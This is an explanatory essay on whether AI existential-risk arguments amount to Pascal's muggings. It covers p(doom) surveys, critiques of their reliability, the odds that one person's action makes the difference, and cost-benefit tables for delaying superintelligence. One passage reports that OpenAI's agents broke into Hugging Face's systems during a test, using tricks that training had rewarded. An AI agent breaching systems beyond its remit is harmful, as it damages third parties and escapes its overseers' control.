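Yudkowsky had rejected the astronomical argument two years earlier, in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. The essay quotes Rabi telling Fermi that a 10 percent chance of a nuclear chain reaction isn't remote. The physicist Leo Szilard had been trying to persuade Fermi to take the possibility seriously.

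Yudkowsky thought the real mistake was Fermi's 10 percent estimate, although the story seems to support multiplying a low probability by a large impact. As far as Yudkowsky knew, Fermi had no physical reason for such a low figure. Nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction yet, but that was to be expected even if chain reactions were possible. Physicists would have had to discover some new fact to learn that they were impossible. Szilard and Rabi saw this at the time. If Fermi had seen it too, he would have assigned a high probability and would not have needed to multiply a low one by the size of the impact.

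Yudkowsky warned that correcting only one of two errors in one's reasoning can be worse than correcting neither. Someone who invents low probabilities for alarming ideas, then multiplies them by huge stakes, may act sensibly because the two errors offset each other. If he stops multiplying but keeps inventing low probabilities, he will ignore real dangers.

Yudkowsky said he rejected "all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. He argued that humanity faces several technologies that could decide its future, including AI and advanced biotechnology, so if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the outcome, there should be another with a better chance. He later added that one more dollar can only slightly raise the probability that a large effort succeeds, but that donating it isn't Pascal's wager if the effort as a whole has a serious chance of success. It would be Pascal's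 wager if the whole route to a good outcome had only a tiny chance and its supporters used the size of the payoff to end the discussion.

His rule about the chain reaction is harder to apply to AI. Szilard and Rabi had a good theory of the nucleus, and in 1942 physicists used the same kind of physics to show that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligent AI would do. Yudkowsky's other example was molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, which he expected to work because known physics seems to allow it. Nobody had built such machines when he wrote, so the example couldn't show that his method was reliable.

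### Counting only the people alive now

Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the same distinction more bluntly. Brennan calls people "very silly" if they think a one in a sextillion (10^21) chance of improving the far future makes something the most important thing they could do, and "equally silly" if they use that argument to dismiss all work on existential risk.

For a magazine article, Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within ten years. They said 10, 20 or 50 percent, and occasionally 99. None of them gave a tiny probability and then appealed to future generations. By contrast, the developers of a malaria vaccine would be baffled if someone asked whether it might kill everyone on Earth. Brennan's own guess for AI is about 1 percent, roughly the share of Americans who are in prison or jail, and people reason about chances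 of that size all the time.

These answers are good evidence that AI safety workers don't usually reason like the conference-goers of 2015. They are weaker evidence about the danger, as Brennan also says, because the people who take jobs in the field are the ones who were convinced of it.

The simplest calculation is in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* by the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026). Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then gave up mathematical research for AI safety, had asked Gowers to advise his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers reasoned that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8.3 billion), counting only people already alive.

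In this calculation, 0.1 percent means a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk is 10 percent and mathematicians instead remove a thousandth of it, they still save 830,000 lives in expectation. Gowers doesn't say that mathematicians can achieve either reduction. Until recently he had worried more about climate change, and he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view of the risk.

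One advantage of counting only people alive today is that the argument for an AI safety programme can fail. At $2,000 per death prevented, $1 billion spent on bed nets would prevent 500,000 deaths. To match that, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the risk of extinction by 500,000 / 8.3 billion, or about 0.006 percentage points. People can argue sensibly about whether a given programme would achieve this. If they count 10^52 future lives instead, lowering the probability of extinction by 5 × 10^−47 is enough, and nobody could show that a programme had fallen short.

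### What researchers and forecasters estimate

People in the field call their probability of such a catastrophe their p(doom). The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about it several times. Its main question is how likely they think AI progress is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question doesn't specify a time frame, and it covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

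AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the same question in the 2023 survey.

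The estimates vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers in the newest survey said 1 percent or less and another quarter said 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The table also includes results from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, whose participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

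| Who answered | Outcome | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 | extinction by 2100 | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction by 2100 | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Well-known individuals differ even more. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, has put the risk below 0.01 percent. Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate it. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) reports about 2 percent for Sam Altman, the head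 of OpenAI, and 25 percent for Amodei, who was talking about things going very badly and not only about extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites about 50 percent from the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. It also cites a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who assumes that governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down.

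People don't always repeat these figures accurately. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", which ends much sooner.

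Other surveys cover lesser disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. But the examples of a catastrophe included a $100 billion financial loss, which a single bad hurricane can cause, so these answers shouldn't be read as estimates of the chance of extinction.

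In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts survey question. Their median estimate was 10 percent, and nine in ten estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models were trained on much of the same public debate, so their agreement is hardly independent confirmation.

### The dispute over reliability

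In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. If two people announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people have forgotten to ask for evidence when the predictions are about AI.

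Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction by AI. We can learn little from the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers have a well-tested model of asteroid impacts, but nobody has one for AI. The remaining way is personal judgment. The tournament's organisers published the participants' reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor found these were mostly the sort of speculation anyone might offer.

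Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions may not show whether to trust her estimates of very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million risk. Showing that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, and around a trillion with another method, the Brier score.

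Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. With the logarithmic score, about 100,000 questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones, and about 1,000 if every event also had a true probability below 1 percent. Researchers could therefore detect this habit by testing people on rare events. They would still have to assume that skill at predicting rare floods or bankruptcies carries over to predicting extinction by AI, which nobody can test.

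Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment in AI safety circles. The audience at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before anyone had spoken, about three times the researchers' mean. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In the newest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098.

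In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, defended forecasting by replying that words such as "negligible" are also estimates, only vaguer ones. Numerical forecasts have been useful for other events with few precedents. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent by 11 February 2022, while some published articles still predicted that it wouldn't. Russia invaded on 24 February.

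This is a fair point about wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that forecasting works in geopolitics, where there have been many previous crises and forecasters soon find out whether they were right.

Another of Hickman's examples shows a better use for probabilities, though not quite in the way Hickman intended. Someone gives AI a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. She also thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in 1,000. These numbers can't all be right. The possibility of the attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, so her present estimate should be at least ten times as high. Nobody could have found this inconsistency if she had only said that the risk was very low.

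One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty also weakens their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk at all. Another said that a p(doom) figure doesn't specify what the forecaster assumes people will do about the danger. If she gives a low figure because she expects governments to step in, it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason for them not to.

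The unreliability matters more for some decisions than for others. The table shows what it would cost to save as many people with bed nets as a programme would save by removing a tenth of the risk, assuming the price stayed at $2,000 per death prevented.

| Estimate of the risk | Lives saved in expectation | Cost of saving as many with bed nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (LeCun's upper limit) | 83,000 | $166 million |
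| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 3.2 million | $6.3 billion |
| 10% (median AI researcher) | 83 million | $166 billion |

A $100 million programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile in every row, but a $50 billion one would be worthwhile only in the last. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to policies that depend on a particular figure is therefore strong when the policy is drastic and weaker when it is cheap. They recommend policies that would help across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers went further and favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

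### Which argument the critics hit

Narayanan and Kapoor mention Pascal's wager when they discuss people who include everyone who might ever be born when weighing existential risk. On that view, they say, existential risk would always be everyone's top priority. This is a good objection to the astronomical argument. They then admit that a 1 percent risk to billions of living people would also justify drastic action, so they have to answer the ordinary-risk argument by disputing the 1 percent estimate.

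The warnings of September 2026 drew new criticism. Homeland Security Newswire objects that once extinction appears on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other side becomes tolerable. This is true of Bostrom's 10^52 lives but not of Gowers's calculation, in which lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 8.3 million lives. A policy that lowered the risk by that much but killed ten million people would do more harm than good. The Newswire's warning against treating a terrible outcome as a probable one applies to anyone who raises their estimate of the probability because the stakes are high.

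Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula in which risk is hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. He notes that the exposure could include every human life until the Sun burns out. This point applies to the astronomical argument but not to Hubinger's warning that week, which was about people dying within ten years. Benthall's complaint that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard is a problem for both arguments, since nobody can estimate the probability of something undefined.

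In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) addresses only the estimates. She argues that the 10 percent figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it, and that it distracts from what is really going on. If she is right, the ordinary-risk argument can't rely on such estimates, but that doesn't make it a mugging, because a figure without data can be too low as easily as too high.

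Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, both longtime critics of apocalyptic claims about the environment, are also sceptical of p(doom). In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The writers argue that the agents were using tricks that training had rewarded, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards. They see no clear evidence of dangerous behaviour in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

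They don't conclude that AI is safe. They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads, even though hundreds of millions of people or more could die. They take this to show that extinction is the wrong standard. That view is compatible with the ordinary-risk argument but not with the astronomical argument, which depends on the difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone. A one in 1,000 chance of a war that kills a billion people is an expected loss of a million lives, whether or not anyone survives to rebuild.

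The programmer Bram Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, accuses some AI safety institutes of Pascal's mugging. He imagines a stranger who claims to be a stranded alien and asks for $20 to repair his ship, promising to return with enough wealth to create a utopia. People who paid every such stranger would soon have nothing left for a real alien, so Cohen says the right answer is to ask for evidence. He thinks institutes that study AI safety without building AI resemble the stranger, because they make grand claims and have achieved very little. He also calls it speculation that AI must bring disaster, and says it is just as plausible that AI will bring utopia and we should hurry.

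Cohen later explained to a reader that he considered the chance of an AI catastrophe small but not tiny, and that he considered the chance of these particular researchers preventing one tiny. Many researchers put the chance of disaster at 5 percent or more, far above the chance anyone gives the alien, but that doesn't rebut his objection. Nor does a comparison with voting, such as the one in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* (Wiblin 2015), unless safety research has at least as good a chance of helping as a ballot does. One of Brennan's readers, who works in AI safety, thought this was the best version of the charge, because a typical person's influence on the risk may be tiny even if the risk itself is far from tiny.

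## Whether one's own action lowers the risk or raises it

The philosopher Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, criticises both defenders of AI safety and those who call it a Pascal's mugging. Defenders often answer the charge by saying that p(doom) is high. Thornley thinks this is the wrong probability to cite, because the charge is about one person's chance of making the difference. He also thinks the critics are wrong, because that chance isn't so small.

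### God's coin

Suppose everybody knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You think there is one chance in a bajillion that he is telling the truth, and he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you say this looks like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be one, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50 percent.

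Nobody would hand over a wallet on hearing that. The 50 percent is the baseline risk, the probability of the catastrophe if you do nothing. Your wallet matters only if the stranger is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, and the chance of both is one in two bajillion. The example doesn't depend on the theology. One LessWrong commenter agreed that the offer would still be a mugging if an asteroid with an even chance of hitting the Earth replaced the coin.

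A very high p(doom) can even strengthen the charge of Pascal's mugging. Your act averts a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have happened without it and doesn't happen with it. So your chance of averting the catastrophe can't be higher than the baseline risk or humanity's chance of surviving with your help. Someone who thinks humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, whatever anybody does, must also think that her own chance of saving it is at most one in a million.

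*Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer's speech for the rationalist festival Secular Solstice, applies this to the most pessimistic people in the field. On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky suggested that humanity's odds of survival were now so poor that people should aim to "die with dignity", and count doubling those odds as progress even though they would stay close to zero. Speyer replies that if the odds are that low, appealing to a bright future is Pascalian too. But he doubts that they are. Even if a person's best model implies almost no hope, the model may be wrong, and her overall estimate should allow for that.

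Thornley briefly explains his optimism. He says the outcome is still undecided, and he thinks his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so a reader can influence them through a chain of other people. He concludes that a reader's chances of affecting the outcome are far better than one in a bajillion.

If influence must pass through four steps to reach the president, and has a 10 percent chance at each, it gets there one time in 10,000. At 1 percent a step, it gets there one time in 100 million, and the president must then do something that works. A commenter asked Thornley for his estimate, and how high it would have to be to justify a whole career rather than a small precaution like wearing a seat belt. The second question is a good one. Speyer puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at about one in 100 million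 and still favours wearing the belt, but fastening it takes only two seconds, compared with 40 years for a career.

### Who is deciding

Some readers thought Thornley had misunderstood the people he was correcting. One said that people who mention a high p(doom) are usually discussing what a government or society should do, and are answering critics who think the danger itself is far-fetched. In that setting, pointing to a high risk is enough to answer the critics, because both sides assume a determined government could lower it. Thornley accepted this, but he had mostly seen the argument used to reply to individuals who feared they were being mugged into working on AI safety. For them, the step from "the risk is high" to "you can lower it" is too doubtful to leave unstated.

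A government can pass laws, inspect companies and negotiate with other governments, so its chance of making the difference may be a sizeable fraction of the baseline risk. It can still choose a useless policy, but its position is unlike that of the victim in Pascal's Mugging, who has only a minuscule chance of affecting the outcome by handing over the money.

Another commenter changed the story in the alley so that a huge number of people can each pay. Each payment moves the coin a little, and together the payments are certain to turn it. Everyone should then want all the payments to go ahead, even though each one is as unlikely to matter as before. The commenter thought the same was true of 10,000 altruists who work on AI safety and together lower the risk noticeably.

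This is right when the small chances come from dividing up a real effect, but in Thornley's story the chance is small because the stranger is probably lying. If he is, handing over a bajillion wallets will achieve no more than handing over one.

### Wiblin's team of five

Wiblin's 2015 comparison of safety research with voting included an example of what somebody in the field might believe:

- There is a 10 percent chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within 100 years.
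- There is a 30 percent chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier.
- Five suitable people who start now, and continue for their whole working lives, add 1 percent of that 30 percent.

The team's chance of making the difference is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 0.03 percent. Each member's share is 0.006 percent, or about one in 16,700.

These inputs are dated. Wiblin reckoned that five people would increase the existing effort by 20 percent, which implies a field of about 25. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a single open letter in 2026 about preparing to slow AI development. Signing a letter isn't the same as working in safety research, but five newcomers would clearly be a much smaller addition now. The 10 percent, however, now looks low to many researchers.

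Suppose that a superintelligence would kill everyone alive if nobody had solved the safety problem. Each member of Wiblin's team then saves about 500,000 lives in expectation (0.00006 × 8.3 billion). Somebody who instead gave $20,000 a year to bed nets for 40 years would prevent 400 deaths at $2,000 each. Even if Wiblin's estimate were a thousand times too high, the team member would still save slightly more lives, without counting any future generations. That margin is comfortable, but three guesses that are each ten times too high would use up nearly all of it.

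### Dividing one chance into many

The table applies a strict cut-off of one in 10,000 to Wiblin's team. Yudkowsky uses that figure as an example of a chance too small to plan a life around. The table assumes that a career lasts 40 years and that the contributions can simply be added together.

| What the decision is about | Chance of making the difference | Above 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Five teams of five | 1 in 670 | yes |
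| One team of five | 1 in 3,300 | yes |
| One member's career | 1 in 16,700 | no |
| One year of one member's career | 1 in 670,000 | no |

A funder who follows the rule should pay for the team, but each of the five people who would join it should refuse if they follow the same rule. The work is the same in the second and third rows, so the verdict depends on how someone describes the decision. The EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* gives a more extreme example. An existential risk of one in 100 per century is equivalent to about one in 5 billion per minute, so a person who asked herself every minute whether to worry about it would always say no.

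This reasoning would cause problems for airlines. Lewis (2023) points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that most people admire pilots who practise for emergencies they will probably never face.

*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) considers the objection that people who ignore tiny probabilities may ignore the far future, because no single act is likely to affect it. According to the EA Forum's *Summary* of the paper, Kosonen replies with an example in which an asteroid is about to hit the Earth and humanity has many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. If everyone skips a defence because it probably won't matter, no defences are launched.

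The benefit of adding more defences depends on why each one is unlikely to work. Suppose there are 100,000 rockets, each with a one in 100,000 chance of deflecting the asteroid. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 63 percent. But if they all share one untested design, and one in 100,000 is the chance that the design works, launching all of them is no better than launching one.

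Wiblin's calculation contains both kinds of uncertainty. The 1 percent is a share of a common effort, and more teams can add to it. The 10 percent and the 30 percent are the same for every team, so no number of extra teams can raise the chance of making the difference above 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 percent.

Yudkowsky avoids the division problem by applying his rule against tiny chances to the whole effort rather than to each dollar. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* recommends that a donor choosing between two projects compare how much the next dollar given to each would add to the probability of a good outcome.

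This seems the right way to treat both the team and its members. But a worthless project can belong to a promising effort, and its managers would benefit from being judged by the effort's chances, so the donor still has to estimate what the next dollar would do.

Kosonen thinks $1 billion spent on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000, and regards that estimate as conservative. A reduction of that size would save 83,000 of the people now alive in expectation, whereas $1 billion spent on bed nets would save 500,000. If the true reduction is one in 10,000, the AI safety spending would save 830,000, more than the bed nets. For a donor who counts only people now alive, the choice therefore depends on whether the true reduction is more than about six times the conservative estimate. That is an ordinary disagreement, and calling either choice a mugging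 doesn't help to resolve it.

### Safety work that backfires

All these figures assume that safety work can only help or do nothing. Under Thornley's post, a commenter objected that small chances of averting a catastrophe come with small chances of causing one. Thornley agreed that both belong in the calculation:

change in the risk = chance of causing the catastrophe − chance of averting it

The commenter added that many people in the field believe some of its respected projects are making things worse, but disagree about which ones. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant was confident about only two kinds of safety work, the mathematical theory of agents and the study of how neural networks work inside. The participant couldn't tell whether the rest, including tests of AI models and nearly all work on regulation, was good, bad or neutral on balance. Someone else replied that every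 part of the field has at least a 10 percent chance of doing harm, but that the field's work as a whole substantially lowers the risk in expectation.

Those two positions differ less than they seem to. If a project has a 40 percent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 10 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, it is still a good bet. But the percentages came from the participants' intuition, and it would be hard to refute someone who said 25 and 25.

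The EA Forum essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers will take more risk than is good for humanity. Suppose a company will launch a powerful system only if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 10 percent. The chance is 20 percent, so it waits. Then a researcher publishes a technique that cuts the chance to 8 percent, and the company launches, which raises the risk to everyone from zero to 8 percent.

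Founding a careful AI company is a larger gamble of the same kind. Amodei justifies Anthropic by arguing that it can set an example competitors have to follow. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which induces others to race. He considers its standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the example it sets doesn't make up for the racing. Nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic could be raising or lowering the risk overall.

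### The case for hurrying

Speyer notes that the logic is the same when a stranger promises a utopia instead of threatening a catastrophe. One of Thornley's readers suggested an updated version of the mugging, in which someone tells the head of Microsoft that for $140 billion they will create God and he can be God's boss.

The most respectable argument of this form is in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). The paper estimates that the local supercluster of galaxies has 10^13 stars, that a civilisation could use each one to run 10^42 computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second. The supercluster could therefore support 10^38 simulated minds at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. If all the settlers are biological humans, the loss is still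 more than 10^13 lives per second. On these estimates, hardly any charity could do as much good as bringing settlement forward by one second.

Bostrom then reverses the conclusion, arguing that anyone who counts all possible future people should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, and extinction would lose all of that time. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and a year's delay is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion.

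Some people once argued for building AI quickly, before self-replicating nanobots could kill everyone, whereas the usual assumption now is that AI is the danger and delay the remedy. Bouchard (2026) collects these older arguments in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing “grey goo” nanotech doom?* In 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival, expected a nanotechnology war between 2003 and 2015, and wanted a superhuman AI to arrive first. The institute that later became MIRI guessed in 2000 that it would build one between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence would help humanity survive nanotechnology, while getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

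Bouchard pretends to be convinced. If hurrying has one chance in 10^40 of saving 10^52 future lives, it saves a trillion lives in expectation, and at $3,000 a life the world should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion. Bouchard then asks for funding, claiming at least one chance in 10^48 of building friendly AI within twenty years on $1 million a year. Multiplying 10^52 lives by 10^−48 gives 10,000 lives, worth $30 million, which is more than the project's maximum cost of $20 million.

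The joke applies to anyone whose argument relies on 10^52 lives. Yudkowsky's argument in 1999 was different, because a 70 percent chance of extinction isn't tiny. His forecast was bad, and no nanotechnology war had happened by 2015. He and his co-author Nate Soares now want governments to ban advanced AI worldwide. He went from urging haste to urging a ban because he changed his mind about the dangers of AI, not about the stakes, which in 1999 were already the survival of humanity.

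### Hurrying for the sake of people alive now

Leaving out future generations removes the astronomical numbers, and with them the strongest reason to wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only existing people. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded and medicine could then hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it immediately kills everybody. Launching raises life expectancy if

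(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success meant only 20 extra years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer, the best delay is usually a few years. The delay is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily, because there is no need to wait long if it improves very fast and usually little point in waiting if it hardly improves. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

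None of this is a Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities are large and 1,400 years is a modest gain for this subject. But the 97 percent depends on valuing the 1,400th year of life as much as the next one. Someone who thought the long life only twice as good as the 40 years she already expects would accept at most a 50 percent risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent" and counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for it. In the preface to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he has left out other important factors, including the perspective that aims to minimise existential risk.

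Bostrom's two papers differ greatly on how much a year's delay in building superintelligence must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would immediately prevent all those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile for existing people only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. For someone who counts all future people, a reduction of one in a billion is enough. People who defend AI safety without appealing to future generations avoid the charge of mugging, but they have to give much more weight to the deaths that would occur during a delay.

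### When opposite claims cancel

Two opposite claims about extreme, unlikely outcomes cancel if nobody has any reason to think one likelier than the other, which was the point of the many-gods objection. That is rarely true of AI projects. Suppose a funder thinks a project has 10 chances in a million of averting extinction and 9 in a million of causing it. On those figures, the project saves 8,300 present lives in expectation. If the chance of causing extinction is actually 11 in a million, it loses 8,300 in expectation.

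A funder who can't tell whether a project would lower the risk or raise it can reasonably fund something else, or pay someone to investigate. A funder who counts 10^52 future lives doesn't have these options. A one-in-a-million change in the risk is then worth 10^46 lives in one direction or the other, so even the slightest hunch about the direction outweighs every other cause. Counting more lives makes it far more important to know the direction but doesn't help the funder find it.

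Knowing the mechanism can help show whether an action lowers the risk or raises it. A common objection to slowing AI in the United States is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models and copy methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would also lose about six months of material to learn from. The article concludes that limits on computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Even if the estimates are inexact, this reliance on American work makes China less likely to overtake the United States than it would be if the two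 countries developed AI independently.

Other ways a pause could fail are harder to assess. Bostrom's list includes research moving to the military or to less scrupulous developers, and chips stockpiled during the pause causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. One critic answered that these are unsuccessful pauses, and that a successful one would prevent such outcomes. That is true, but people who campaign for a pause can't ensure that it will be a successful one. Fist and Khan favour measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, such as preparing the means to slow AI before deciding whether to use them.

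### A delay of two or three days

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next AI model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. That estimate comes from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, and Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

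Amodei also proposed that companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. According to the forecasting model, if Anthropic kept this up while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay it by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

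The table shows how much each delay would have to lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile, using the two estimates of the loss from a year's delay. Here, a delay means a delay to superintelligence itself.

| Measure | Delay | Reduction needed, counting people alive now | Reduction needed, counting all future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2.5 days | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 150 billion |
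| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 13 billion |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 4 months | 1 in 400 | 1 in 3 billion |
| A ten-year slowdown | 10 years | 1 in 13 | 1 in 100 million |

The middle column is too demanding, since no superintelligence would end all deaths on its first day and it might fail to end any. Even so, people can argue about whether a delay would meet the column's figures. If each year of extra safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point, the pretraining delay of two and a half days lowers it by about one in 15,000, slightly more than the table requires. If a year lowers the risk by only half a point, the delay lowers it by less than the table requires.

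Lifland's model estimates how much time a measure would gain, but someone still has to estimate how people would use it. A delay of two or three days can hardly put a country six months behind in the lead, but a competing company nearby may be much closer. In the open letter that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, AI company employees asked for an international effort partly for this reason, since slowing down requires cooperation between companies and eventually between governments. The AI Futures Project wants a delay of far more than six weeks. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposes to postpone superintelligence until 2040, make AI companies more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, that plan belongs in the bottom row, and someone who counts only people alive today should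 support it only if it would reduce the risk by about eight percentage points.

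## Rules against muggings, applied to every case

People who dismiss AI safety as a Pascal's mugging rely, often without stating it, on a rule about which unlikely outcomes to ignore. One way to test such a rule is to apply it to other cases. Under a good rule, the mugger's victim would keep his five dollars, but airlines would still train pilots for engine failures and astronomers would still look for asteroids. If a rule passes that test and still justifies dismissing AI safety, the critics have a strong case.

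MattAlexander (2025) asked LessWrong readers what rule they used and listed nine possible answers in *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*. One is to have no rule, on the view that there are only good and bad bets. Another is to go by "vibes", which might mean ignoring any probability below 10 percent unless acting on it seems normal, as with wearing a seat belt.

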